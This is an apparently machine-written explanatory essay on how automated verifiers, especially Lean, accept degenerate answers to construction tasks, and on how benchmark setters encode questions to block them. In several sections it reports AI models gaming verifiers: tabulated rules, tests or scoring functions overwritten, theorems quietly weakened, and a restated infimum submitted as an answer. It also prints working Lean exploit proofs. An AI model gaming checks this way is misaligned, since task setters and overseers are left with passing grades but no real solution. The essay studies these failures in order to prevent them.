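# Degenerate answers to construction tasks under automated verifiers

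## Construction tasks and how a correct verifier can accept an empty answer

Many tasks in mathematics, programming and science are construction tasks, which ask for an object such as a number, a set, a program or a molecule. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects each submitted object without human judgement. Verifiers make grading easy and repeatable, and AI developers use them both to measure what a model can do and to train it. But a verifier tests only the written condition, and an object can meet that condition without solving the intended problem.

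The expected answer to the task "find all real x with x² = 4" is {2, −2}. Another answer is {x | x² = 4}, which reads "the set of all x with x² = 4". This is correct, since the set contains exactly 2 and −2, but useless, because it only restates the question. The proof assistant Lean accepts both answers, and *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to describe a gap in the automatic checking of mathematics.

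### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics for a computer to check. A statement in Lean is an exact claim, such as "there is a set S such that, for every real x, x belongs to S if and only if x² = 4", and a proof is code that establishes it. Users usually generate that code with short commands called tactics instead of writing it in full. A small program called the kernel then checks the result. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic does not make the system unsound.

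Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", which closes a goal without proving it. It lets users leave a gap while they work on something else, but a grader must reject any proof that contains it. A "sorry" can be hidden in an earlier lemma. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, describes how to find it. Lean converts every "sorry" into an axiom, and one command lists all the axioms a theorem depends on.

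To answer the question about x² = 4, a solver supplies a witness, the concrete object offered to show that something meeting the condition exists, and then proves that it meets the condition. For {2, −2}, this proof is the simple mathematics the question is meant to elicit. Substitution shows that 2 and −2 are solutions, since 2² and (−2)² both equal 4. To show that there are no others, the solver rewrites x² = 4 as (x − 2)(x + 2) = 0 and uses the fact that a product of real numbers is zero only if one of the factors is zero.

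Proving that {x | x² = 4} is the solution set of x² = 4 doesn't require solving the equation. The Lean community's *Maths in Lean* explains that Lean defines a set as a predicate, a function that takes an element and returns a proposition about it. Belonging to {x | x² = 4} therefore means satisfying x² = 4, and the claim to prove unfolds into "x² = 4 if and only if x² = 4". Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, print the whole proof for the equivalent equation x² − 4 = 0. It contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and takes three short lines: name the set, take an arbitrary x, and observe that the two sides are identical.

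In Lean, a finite list has a different type from a set. A list is built one element at a time, so a solver who has to supply one must name its members, here 2 and −2. A set defined by a property can be infinite, and a solver can write it down without knowing any of its members.

### The accepted set and the intended set

*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (Simon, Eble and Radons, 2026) gives a general definition that covers all such tasks. A relation R(x, y) specifies which candidates y are valid for an input x. Here x is the whole question, not the unknown in an equation. Given x, the task is to construct a y for which R(x, y) holds. An input may have no valid candidate, exactly one, or many. The verifier is a procedure that always halts and returns 1 if R(x, y) holds and 0 otherwise.

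A verifier that fits that definition is flawless, but it can still accept degenerate answers, because the R that the task setter wrote is usually broader than what the setter had in mind. For an input x, the accepted set contains every y for which R(x, y) holds, and the intended set contains every y that the setter would recognise as having done the job. A degenerate answer is in the accepted set but not the intended set, and does none of the work the setter wanted to elicit.

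*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes a similar distinction using two functions, one for the verifier's verdict and one for correctness, each equal to 0 or 1. Its analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, so the intended set lies inside the accepted set, and focuses on incorrect responses that the verifier accepts (verdict 1, correctness 0). The correctness function is easy to define on paper, but a setter who could program it would use it as the verifier.

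In the x² = 4 example, {2, −2} and {x | x² = 4} are the same set. Lean can prove them equal, so any property of one is a property of the other, and no condition on the set itself can accept the first and reject the second. They differ only as written expressions. The intended set therefore has to be a collection of expressions, here perhaps "explicit lists of numerals", but R is a condition on the object that an expression denotes, so it holds for both answers or for neither.

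Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) encounter this difficulty in *Beyond Theorem Proving*, using similar definitions. They treat a problem as a predicate P on answers. Solving it means finding a term â, built only from variables that come before the unknown, and proving P(â). They prove that their framework is sound, meaning every answer it produces satisfies P, but they concede that shortcuts remain. For example, a solver asked to calculate the limit of 2/n as n grows without bound can return the expression "the limit of 2/n". A human judge would prefer 0, but the soundness theorem does not rule out the unevaluated limit, because it satisfies P.

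Simplification is the extreme case. One of the problems Liu and colleagues list is to simplify √(28x) · √(15x) · √(21x), and the answer is 42x√(5x). Any correct answer must equal the original expression, so a condition that tested only for equality would accept the original expression unchanged.

### Four forms of question

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean*, write questions of this kind as logical formulas. A "find any" question asks for one object that meets a condition:

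∃Ψ ∀X. P(X) → Q(X, Ψ(X))

A "find all" question asks for every such object:

∃Ψ ∀X. P(X) → ∀Y (Y ∈ Ψ(X) ↔ Q(X, Y))

X stands for the quantities given in the question, P for the assumptions about them, Y for a possible answer, and Q for the condition on answers. The solver must produce Ψ, a function that takes X and returns an object in the first formula or a set of objects in the second. Because ∃Ψ comes first, a single Ψ must work for every X that satisfies P. If the question gives no quantities, as with x² = 4, there is no X, and Ψ is the object or set itself.

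Suppose three colleagues want to meet next month. X is their three calendars, P is the assumption that each one covers the month, and Q(X, Y) means that everyone is free on day Y.

"Name a day when we are all free" is a find-any question. With the calendars fixed, "the 14th" is a correct answer if everyone is free then, even if everyone is also free on the 20th. If no day works, the question has no answer and the formula is false.

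"List every day when we are all free" is a find-all question. The double arrow requires that every listed day be free and that every free day be listed, so an empty list is correct when there are no free days.

"What is the earliest day when we are all free?" is an extremal question, meaning a find-any question that requires both that Y qualifies and that nothing smaller does. Sun and colleagues take their example from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. An isosceles triangle ABC has AB = BC, and I is the centre of its inscribed circle. The perimeters of ABC and AIC are in the ratio 125 to 6, and all side lengths of both triangles are whole numbers. The contest asks for the smallest possible AB, which is 245. Lean accepts a proof with 245 as the witness, but it also accepts one whose witness is an expression for the minimum of the set of possible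 values, which only restates the question.

A setter who does not know the answer to a yes/no question, such as "Is there any day when we are all free?", must guess the answer to turn the question into a claim. The setter can avoid guessing by using a neutral claim: either there is such a day or there is not. Hirtz and colleagues show what happens when "is there an integer n with n² + 1 = 0?" is restated this way. The law of excluded middle, the logical principle that either a proposition or its negation holds, gives a complete one-step proof of the neutral claim, but the proof does not show whether such an integer exists.

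### Restated, vacuous and tabulated answers

A restated answer returns the question's own description as the object asked for. Examples are {x | x² = 4}, the unevaluated limit, the minimum of the set of possible values, and a colleague's reply of "the earliest day when we are all free" to the scheduling question. Some restated answers are harder to spot. Liu and colleagues point out that a solver can prove that a valid object exists and then apply the axiom of choice, which in Lean turns that proof into a term for such an object without identifying which one. The existence proof may have taken real effort, but the person who asked still has no usable value.

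A vacuous answer, typically an empty, constant or otherwise trivial object, passes because the written condition is weak. Lin and colleagues describe a case where translation weakened the condition. A word problem asks how many children share 12 candies if each child gets 4, and the answer is 3. The program that translated it into Lean dropped the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. The answer 1 then passes, as it would for any number of candies. So does 6, though it is an ordinary wrong answer rather than a vacuous one. The translation is an unfaithful statement, a formal statement whose meaning differs from the original question's. Restoring the missing condition would exclude both 1 and 6, whereas no extra condition on the set of solutions would exclude {x | x² = 4}. The neutral yes/no claim is a purer case of weakness because it holds whatever the facts are.

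A tabulated answer lists the cases under check instead of giving the general rule. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, each labelled "eastbound" or "westbound", and asked for a rule that explains the labels. In their smallest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", and the tabulated answer is "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". A verifier that checks only whether the submission reproduces the labels will accept either. The rule would classify a third train and the table would not, so they are different objects, unlike the two descriptions of {2, −2}. A table can also be written in the syntax of a general rule. GPT-5 submitted one under which a train is eastbound if it has this particular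 car, or that one, and so on through a list of individual cars.

Helff and colleagues observed tabulated answers only in models trained on verifiers' verdicts. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward of 1 for each attempt the verifier accepts and 0 for each it rejects. Training then makes rewarded attempts more likely. All accepted answers receive the same reward, so training does not favour {2, −2} over {x | x² = 4}.

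### Failures of a different sort

A verifier that accepts a degenerate answer has correctly checked the condition it was given. This distinguishes degenerate answers from three other failures that can look identical in a table of scores.

A false proof is one that the verifier accepts even though it does not establish the claim. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents an example from versions of Lean before 4.20.0, where a tactic named "apply?" could report success although no theorem had gone through the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean proofs, depended on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but the fixed version still accepts {x | x² = 4}, and accepting it is correct under Lean's rules.

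Another is tampering with the grader. Helff and colleagues list forms that other researchers have reported in coding tasks: models overwrite the tests, replace the scoring function, delete assertions, or end the program before a failing check can run. A clean copy of the grader on a separate machine would reject that work but would still accept a degenerate answer.

The remaining one is changing the question. While building a system that writes proofs, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) observed in *QED* that models quietly weaken a conclusion or strengthen an assumption, then prove the easier problem. Comparing the theorem with the original text word by word can expose the substitution, but it finds none for {x | x² = 4}. The Lean Language Reference advises readers to distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The restated answer has a valid proof, and its condition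 on S is faithful to the original and satisfied by exactly one set of real numbers.

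## Deciding what counts as an answer

{2, −2} and {x | x² = 4} are the same set, but as answers they differ in what a reader can do next. A reader can tell from {2, −2} how many solutions there are, which is larger and what they add up to. Given only {x | x² = 4}, the reader must solve the equation first, but can still test whether 7 belongs by squaring it and comparing the result with 4.

Sun and colleagues call a set extensionally defined if the writer lists its elements, and intensionally defined if a predicate specifies them. Many good answers are intensional. No finite list contains all the even integers, for example, so a ban on defining sets by a property would rule out some good answers. Mathematicians and logicians looked for a better criterion decades before anyone trained AI models on verifiers' verdicts, and they reached different conclusions.

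### The cost of using an answer

Wilf (1982), in *What is an Answer?*, took up the question for counting problems. In such a problem there is a finite set Sₙ for each whole number n, and the task is to determine f(n), the number of members of Sₙ. Wilf pointed out that one formula solves every problem of this kind:

f(n) = Σ 1, summed over the members of Sₙ

The formula adds 1 for each member of Sₙ. It is always correct, but Wilf dismissed it as "just a restatement of the question" because it gives the reader no new way to calculate f(n). Using it still requires listing every member of Sₙ and counting them.

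Wilf therefore compared Count(n), the work of calculating f(n) from the proposed solution, with List(n), the work of producing all the members by the fastest known method and counting them. A solution is effective if Count(n)/List(n) tends to 0 as n grows. For problems where f(n) grows faster than any polynomial in n, Wilf added a stricter standard, calling the problem "p-solved" if Count(n) grows only polynomially.

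One of Wilf's examples is the number of ways to rearrange n objects so that none stays in its place. Suppose n guests leave their hats at the door, and Dₙ is the number of ways to hand the hats back so that nobody gets their own. The standard formula is

Dₙ = n! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/n!)

which rearranges to Dₙ = n × Dₙ₋₁ + (−1)ⁿ, starting from D₁ = 0. Each step costs one multiplication and one addition or subtraction. For four guests the steps give 1, then 2, then 9. For ten guests, nine multiplications and nine additions or subtractions give 1,334,961, whereas listing means writing out all 1,334,961 arrangements. For twenty guests the formula takes nineteen of each, and the list has about 9 × 10¹⁷ entries. A computer that produced a billion of them a second would need 28 years. The multiplications get harder as the numbers lengthen, but only polynomially, so the problem is p-solved.

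A formula can meet one of Wilf's two standards and fail the other. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of the pairs, and a known formula counts the different graphs on n unlabelled points by summing over all the ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers. For n = 20 the sum has 627 terms, while there are roughly 6 × 10³⁸ graphs, so using the formula takes far less work than listing the graphs. But the number of terms grows faster than any polynomial in n, so the formula is effective without p-solving the problem.

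The verdict can also change over time, because List(n) refers to the fastest known method. Number theorists used to say there was "no formula" for the number of primes up to n. Wilf took this to mean that nobody had an effective solution, one faster than listing the primes with a good sieve. According to a note added in proof, Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko read a preprint of the article and found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as the square root of n, which counts as an answer in Wilf's sense.

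The same problem shows why the look of a formula is a poor guide. Pak (2018), in *Complexity problems in enumerative combinatorics*, gives this one for the number of primes up to n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

π(n) = Σ ( ⌊((k−1)! + 1)/k⌋ − ⌊(k−1)!/k⌋ ), summed over k from 2 to n

The formula contains only factorials, division, rounding and addition. But by Wilson's theorem, the term for k equals 1 if k is prime and 0 if it is not, so the formula adds 1 for each prime. Pak calls this "iterated divisibility testing in disguise", and it is Wilf's useless formula in different notation.

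Pak concludes that the notion of a good formula is "neither syntactic nor semantic" and depends on the application, so fast computation is not the only criterion. For example, the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the previous two, have several correct formulas. One uses powers of the golden ratio and makes the rate of growth easy to see, while another uses powers of a small matrix and gives a fast algorithm. *What is an answer?* (2018), which returns to Wilf's question, quotes recent textbooks that still decline to define what it means to determine a counting function.

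### Closed forms

When the unknown is a single number, mathematicians often ask for a "closed form", meaning roughly an exact expression in familiar functions. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, proposed a precise definition based on EL ("exponential-logarithmic") numbers. These are the numbers that can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, the exponential function and the natural logarithm. They include e, which is exp(exp(0)), and π, which is −i × log(−1).

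Chow tested the definition on the real root of x + eˣ = 0 and the five roots of 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0. If Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials of complex numbers is true, none of these is an EL number. Joseph Ritt's older class also contains every root of a polynomial whose coefficients are in the class, so it includes the roots of the quintic but, on the same conjecture, still excludes the root of x + eˣ = 0. Chow preferred the narrower class because a closed form ought to be explicit, and most roots of polynomials have no simple explicit expression.

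Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, accept all of these numbers. They find it "increasingly perverse" to treat the roots of 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 differently from those of 2x⁴ − 10x + 5, which radicals can express. For x + eˣ = 0 they use the Lambert W function, where W(x) is a number y satisfying y × eʸ = x. The root is −W(1), and they call W(1) "a splendid closed form".

| Number | Chow's EL numbers | Ritt's class | Borwein and Crandall |
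|---|---|---|---|
| π | in | in | in |
| Roots of 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 = 0 | out, given Schanuel's conjecture | in | in |
| Real root of x + eˣ = 0 | out, given Schanuel's conjecture | out, given Schanuel's conjecture | in |

W(1) is an awkward case because it is defined as the number y for which y × eʸ = 1, so giving it as the answer only restates the problem under a name. Borwein and Crandall accept it because mathematicians have studied W, know its power series and can evaluate it with standard software. None of this would be true of a new symbol that a solver invented for the root of the equation at hand. Borwein and Crandall describe closed form as a "community-varying and epoch-dependent" notion, which seems right, so a setter cannot look up where the boundary lies.

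A setter who has chosen a class of numbers also has to choose the operations for writing them. *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (2026) proves that the number 1 and the operation E(x, y) = exp(x) − log(y) generate exactly Chow's EL numbers, but in that notation x + y takes nine nested uses of E. The setter also has to require the solver to write the number out using the chosen operations, because an answer that only restates the problem can still refer to a number in the class.

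An equation that Chow would call implicit can be a complete answer by Wilf's standard. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015) gives the example of a counting sequence determined only by a polynomial equation for its generating function, the power series whose coefficients are the sequence's terms. The equation lets us compute the terms in polynomial time, so it counts as a good answer even if nobody solves it.

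### What the asker comes to know

Logicians have studied what counts as an answer using ordinary questions such as "Who likes Mary?". Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel (1976) defined a direct answer as one that "completely, but just completely, answers the question" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*). As Wiśniewski (2015) explains in *Semantics of Questions*, a question on their account consists of a set of alternatives and a request. The alternatives here are all the sentences "b likes Mary" in which b is a person's name. The request may be for one example, some examples or a complete list. A complete list must include the claim that nobody else likes Mary, and sometimes also that the names belong to different people.

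For simple questions, this definition is purely syntactic, because it only requires a name in the gap. It works if the language distinguishes names from descriptions, but Lean's type system does not. In the triangle problem, 245 and the expression for the minimum both have the type natural number, so either can fill the gap.

Jaakko Hintikka added a condition on the questioner. A reply is conclusive if it satisfies the questioner without further backing. If the question is "Who likes Mary?", the reply and what the questioner already knows must together entail that there is a particular person whom the questioner knows to like Mary. "John likes Mary" is therefore conclusive only for a questioner who knows who John is. As Aloni explains, this requires the name to refer to the same individual in every situation compatible with what the questioner knows.

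This explains what is wrong with answering "the smallest such n". Suppose that, for all the asker knows, the smallest n with some property could be 12 or 245. "The smallest such n" refers to 12 in one case and 245 in the other, so the asker still doesn't know which number it is, whereas "245" refers to the same number in both cases.

This account is hard to apply to mathematics because standard epistemic logic treats people as knowing every logical consequence of what they know. Given the definition of the property, such a reasoner would already know the smallest n that has it and would have no reason to ask. The account therefore needs an asker with a limited ability to calculate. Jonathan Ginzburg's theory of questions allows for one. As Wiśniewski reports, whether an answer resolves a question in that theory depends on the questioner's purpose and on what they know, including their deductive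 abilities. On that view, the amount of computation Wilf considers matters again, since a description informs an asker only if the asker can feasibly work it out.

Some philosophers would leave purpose out of the definition of an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Braun's view that to answer a question is to provide information about its subject. On this view, "Hong Oak Yun is a person who is over three inches tall" answers "Who is Hong Oak Yun?", however little it helps. Steven Boër and William Lycan hold instead that knowing who someone is requires information relevant in the context. Braun could presumably call {x | x² = 4} a useless answer, but a task setter has to exclude it whether it counts as a useless answer or as no answer at all.

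### Three test cases

The contest problem about the isosceles triangle has the answer 245, and the restated answer is "the least element of S", where S is the set of possible lengths AB. Under Hintikka's condition, the restatement is not an answer for anyone who has not done the calculation. The computation needed to get from the restatement to the number is a weaker objection than one might expect. Wilf's definitions concern how work grows with n, and this problem has no n, but the work can be estimated directly. The ratio of the perimeters gives 12 × AB = 119 × AC + 250 × AI, so AB and AC determine AI. A program that tries the lengths in order reaches AB = 245, AC = 10 and AI = 7 after fewer than 3,000 combinations, in a fraction of a second. The description is therefore almost as useful as the number to an engineer with a computer, but it is worthless as a contest answer because the contest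 tests whether the solver can get from the description to the number.

Consider the question "For which integers n is n² even?" The expected answer is {n | n is even}, and the restated answer is {n | n² is even}. Both define the set by a property, and testing a number against the restatement takes only one extra multiplication, so the two answers differ little in form or computation. Definitions of closed-form numbers do not apply to sets. The expected answer is better because readers already know the even numbers and can name the next one or say how many there are below a million. But if the question is "Which integers are divisible by 2?", {n | n is even} becomes the restatement, so no rule based on the answer alone can judge it correctly for both questions.

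Pak gives an example where the whole difficulty is producing the object. Given a finite set of tiles made of unit squares, the problem is to decide which m-by-n rectangles they can cover without overlaps or rotations. Lam, Miller and Pak proved that, for every such set, some procedure decides this in time proportional to the number of digits in m and n. The proof does not construct the procedure, and no general method can find it from the tiles. "Yes" is a complete answer to whether a fast procedure exists for these tiles, but someone who has rectangles to tile needs the procedure itself. "The procedure the theorem guarantees" refers to a real procedure, but nobody can run it, so this answer fails both Wilf's standard and Hintikka's. A task setter can exclude it by requiring a working program, provided the setter also controls which primitive operations the program may call.

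### What the setter has to decide

A setter has to start from what the answer will be used for, which may be reading off a value, testing candidates, calculating f(n) for large n, or finding out whether the solver can do the derivation. The use determines how much work the answer may leave to the reader, and whether one example is enough or the solver must find them all. The setter also has to decide which functions and sets the reader already understands, since W(1) and "the even numbers" are answers only to people who know them.

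For a single question, a permitted vocabulary (a list of the constants and operations an answer may use) can record many of these decisions. Using the same list for every question causes problems. A list that leaves out sets defined by a property excludes the even numbers, and one that includes factorials, division, rounding and sums allows the useless formula for counting primes.

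## Stating a "find" or "determine" question in a proof assistant

A theorem in Lean is a claim, so someone has to turn a question such as "for which n is 4ⁿ = 64²?" into a claim before a solver can start. The form of that claim affects whether a degenerate answer passes. Hirtz and colleagues compare three encodings: writing the answer into the statement, leaving a slot for it, and asserting that an answer exists.

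### Three encodings

The equation 4ⁿ = 64² comes from one of their worked examples. Since 64 = 4³, the answer is 6, and a setter who knows this can write the number into the theorem:

```lean
theorem exponent (n : ℕ) (h : 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2) : n = 6 := by
  sorry
```

The first bracket introduces a natural number n. The second introduces the assumption, named h, that 4ⁿ = 64². The claim after the colon is n = 6, and the solver replaces "sorry" with a proof. Existing automated provers can attempt a statement in this form without changes. However, the solver no longer has to find 6, and the setter needs a correct answer in advance. If the setter had written 5, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it.

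This theorem shows that no number other than 6 works, but not that 6 does. If the equation were 4ⁿ = 32, which no natural number satisfies, a solver could prove n = 17, because anything follows from a false assumption. The reverse claim, 4⁶ = 64², shows that 6 works but doesn't rule out other solutions, so a question that asks for every solution needs both claims.

A setter who doesn't know the answer can leave an answer slot, a marked place in the formal statement that the solver must fill:

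```lean
def answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem exponent (n : ℕ) (h : 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2) : n = answer := by
  sorry
```

The solver now has to replace both "sorry"s, the upper one with a number and the lower one with a proof. This keeps the question open, but most automated provers treat the theorem and all the definitions above it as read-only and write only the proof. A slot needs software that lets the solver edit one definition besides the proof, and nothing else.

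The remaining encoding asserts that an answer exists:

```lean
theorem exponent : ∃! n : ℕ, 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∃! means "there is exactly one". The solver chooses the number inside the proof, so the setter doesn't need to know the answer or make an exception to the read-only rule. But 6 does not appear in the theorem. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so later work cannot depend on which number a proof used, and anyone who wants the number has to find it in the text of the proof.

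A proof that an answer exists may not identify the answer. For example, suppose the task is to find irrational numbers a and b for which aᵇ is rational. A well-known proof uses √2 raised to the power √2. If that number is rational, a = b = √2 works. If it is irrational, it can serve as a, with b = √2, because aᵇ is then 2. Lean would accept this proof, although it doesn't determine which of the two pairs works.

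Hirtz and colleagues conclude that a formalizer who doesn't know the answer has no fully satisfactory option. Any single proposition will assume a source of correct answers, break the read-only rule or admit logical shortcuts. Breaking the read-only rule seems the least serious of these problems, since better software can deal with it. Their comparison marks only the existence claim as vulnerable to shortcuts, but a solver can put most of the same degenerate answers into a slot.

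### The exploits line by line

For "determine all real x with x² − 4 = 0", the existence claim says that there is a set S containing exactly the solutions. Here is the whole proof with the restated answer:

```lean
theorem roots : ∃ S : Set ℝ, ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ S ↔ x ^ 2 - 4 = 0 := by
  use {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 - 4 = 0}
  intro x
  rfl
```

The `use` line supplies the question's own description as S, `intro` introduces an arbitrary x, and `rfl`, the tactic for claims that hold by reflexivity, finishes the proof. If the statement had a slot of type `Set ℝ`, the solver would write the same set there and keep the last two lines.

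For a yes/no question, the neutral claim "P or not P" has an even shorter proof:

```lean
theorem has_root :
    (∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0) ∨ ¬ (∃ n : ℤ, n ^ 2 + 1 = 0) := by
  exact Classical.em _
```

`Classical.em` is Lean's name for the law of excluded middle, and the underscore is a placeholder for the proposition, which Lean infers. The line would be the same for any other yes/no question.

A slot seems to improve on this, since the setter can ask for a proposition `answer` and a proof of "P if and only if `answer`". Tsoukalas (2024), in *PutnamBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, announced a benchmark that used this form for some of its problems. It consists of formal versions of problems from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Adam Topaz replied that a solver could fill the slot with P itself. Topaz used the Riemann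 hypothesis, then unproved, as the example. In its simplest form the exploit is:

```lean
def answer : Prop := RiemannHypothesis

theorem settled : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := by
  exact Iff.rfl
```

The definition makes `answer` another name for the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem then states that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which `Iff.rfl` proves for any proposition.

Topaz considered changing the slot's type from `Prop`, which covers all propositions, to `Bool`, which has only the values true and false. This does not help, because Lean's classical logic can convert any proposition into a `Bool`. The solver can still write the Riemann hypothesis in the slot without knowing whether its value is true or false.

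Topaz also doubted that requiring the slot to contain the word True or False would help, given the law of excluded middle. Mario Carneiro disagreed, correctly. Excluded middle shows that P is equivalent to True or to False, but not which. A solver who has to write one of the two words must then prove that particular equivalence, which means proving or disproving P. Carneiro pointed out that the requirement applies to the expression as written, so an expression that would only reduce to True or False isn't enough.

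Tsoukalas agreed that this rule is easy to impose on yes/no problems. For other answers, Tsoukalas saw no clear general boundary between closed forms and other expressions, and the benchmark's developers had not tried to specify one.

When the question asks for the least element of a set S of natural numbers, the restated answer is `sInf S`. The name is short for the infimum of a set, its greatest lower bound, which for a nonempty set of natural numbers is the least element:

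```lean
theorem least (S : Set ℕ) (hS : S.Nonempty) : ∃ m : ℕ, IsLeast S m := by
  use sInf S
  exact ⟨Nat.sInf_mem hS, fun n hn => Nat.sInf_le hn⟩
```

`IsLeast S m` means that m belongs to S and no member of S is smaller. The last line proves both parts with facts from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. `Nat.sInf_mem` shows that the infimum of a nonempty set of natural numbers belongs to the set, and `Nat.sInf_le` shows that it is no larger than any member. The proof doesn't depend on what S contains, so it works for every question of this form once the solver has shown that S is nonempty.

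Models do submit such answers. A 2023 Putnam problem asks for the smallest number of ones in the binary form of 2023 × n for a positive whole number n. The answer is 3, but Sun and colleagues show a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that instead gives the infimum of the set of possible counts, an expression copied from the theorem statement.

### What a restatement leaves to prove

Hirtz and colleagues propose a "Law of Syntactic Trivialization", under which a prover can trivially solve any open question if the answer's type lets it define an object by its properties. The law holds for sets of solutions and for slots that hold a proposition, where reflexivity completes the proof. It is too strong for the least element of a set S, because the prover still has to show that S is nonempty.

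In the contest problem about the isosceles triangle, where the smallest possible AB is 245, a solver can do this with any valid triangle. The triangle with AB = 490, AC = 20 and AI = 14 meets all the conditions, so it is enough to complete the proof for `sInf S`, and the solver doesn't have to find the minimum. A proof that the answer is 245 has to exclude every smaller value. The proof that Sun and colleagues print assumes that AB is at most 244, deduces that AC is at most 24 and AI at most 11, and checks the remaining combinations. This argument takes up most of their proof, and the restated answer doesn't require it.

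How much work a solver avoids by restating the question depends on whether the difficulty lies in proving that an answer exists or in finding it. Ramsey's theorem, a standard textbook result, guarantees that there is a smallest n such that any n people include either five who all know each other or five who are all strangers, but finding that n is a notoriously hard problem. Answering `sInf S` avoids almost all of that difficulty. It avoids much less when the question asks for the smallest n at which the number of primes up to n exceeds the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of that number. The estimate is too high for every n that people have checked directly, and it took a 1914 theorem of Littlewood's to show that the count ever exceeds it. A solver who answered `sInf S` would have to prove that part of Littlewood's theorem in Lean, which would be a real achievement even though the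 answer would still not give a number.

The wording of the statement can remove even this remaining work. GPT-5.4's restatement of the Putnam problem required a number equal to the infimum, and the model supplied the infimum itself, so the proof needed only reflexivity. This wording does not require the solver to show that the set is nonempty. Mathlib defines the infimum of the empty set of natural numbers as 0, so if no object met the condition, a solver could still prove that the "smallest" one was 0. `IsLeast` prevents this because it requires the answer to belong to the set.

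When a question asks for any object with a property, a solver who only restates the property has the most left to prove. The solver can use the axiom of choice to write "some object with property P", but must first prove that one exists, which is the whole theorem. Often the easiest way to prove this is to name an object. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee, Jennings and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 1988 problem, which asks for a proof that every composite number ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 with x, y and z positive. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, proved it in Lean by supplying x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, then using standard tactics to check the algebra. Stating the problem as an existence claim worked well here because the model had no easier way to prove it.

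### Answer slots in Formal Conjectures

A setter cannot write the answer into a question that nobody has solved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Of these statements, 1,642 are open research problems. The collection uses answer slots, whose design has changed since the first tagged release.

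Originally, the slot was a piece of notation inside the theorem, `answer(sorry)`. The question "what is the smallest n with property P?" would have read:

```lean
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

The current design moves the slot into a companion definition with a declared type:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
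  sorry
```

The tag `@[question value]` records that the theorem asks for a value. Once someone solves the problem, the maintainers can put the value in the companion definition. To test a new system on the same problem, they reset that definition to `sorry` and leave the theorem unchanged.

Declaring the answer's type prevents the solver from changing the question. Suppose the question is "what is 1/2 × 2?" and the setter writes `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`. Lean determines what kind of numbers the equation uses only after processing both sides. If the solver writes the rational number 1, the division is ordinary division and the equation is true. If the solver writes the natural number 0, Lean treats the numbers on the left as natural numbers too. Division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 is 0 and the equation is again true. With `def foo.answer : ℚ := sorry`, the equation uses rational numbers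 whatever the solver writes, and only 1 is correct.

Placing the definition above the theorem also keeps the slot outside the theorem's variables. Suppose the setter of the exponent question had left a bare slot inside the theorem:

```lean
theorem exponent (n : ℕ) (h : 4 ^ n = 64 ^ 2) : n = sorry := by
  sorry
```

At that point n is already in scope, so the solver can write n in the slot. The claim becomes n = n, which reflexivity proves. In a companion definition, n is not in scope, so the solver has to supply one fixed number. If the correct answer depends on a parameter, the setter can give the slot a function type, such as `ℕ → ℕ`.

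Yes/no questions had a related problem. Paul Erdős asked whether there is a group that can be divided, without overlap, into two or more cosets that all have different sizes. (A coset is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside the larger one.) An early version of the Lean statement introduced a group G with more than one element, then claimed that G has such a division if and only if `answer(sorry)`. This required the same True or False to be right for every such G. The group with two elements can only be divided into two single elements, which are the same size, so True is wrong for that group. If some larger group did have a division, False would be wrong for that one, and neither value could fill the slot even though the answer to Erdős's question would be yes. The corrected statement has "there is a group G such that …" before the slot, so the whole claim has a single truth value.

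The maintainers have since removed slots from yes/no questions. The theorem now states P directly under the tag `@[question]`, and a solver can try to prove either P or its negation, which are separate targets. The law of excluded middle proves neither target, and a solver can no longer fill a slot with P.

*Formal Conjectures* gives the difficulties with quantifiers as one reason for the redesign, and another was to make the statements easier to check with external programs such as Comparator, which Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization also uses. The collection's maintainers use these programs and manual inspection to catch submissions that pass the kernel's checks by altering the surrounding definitions.

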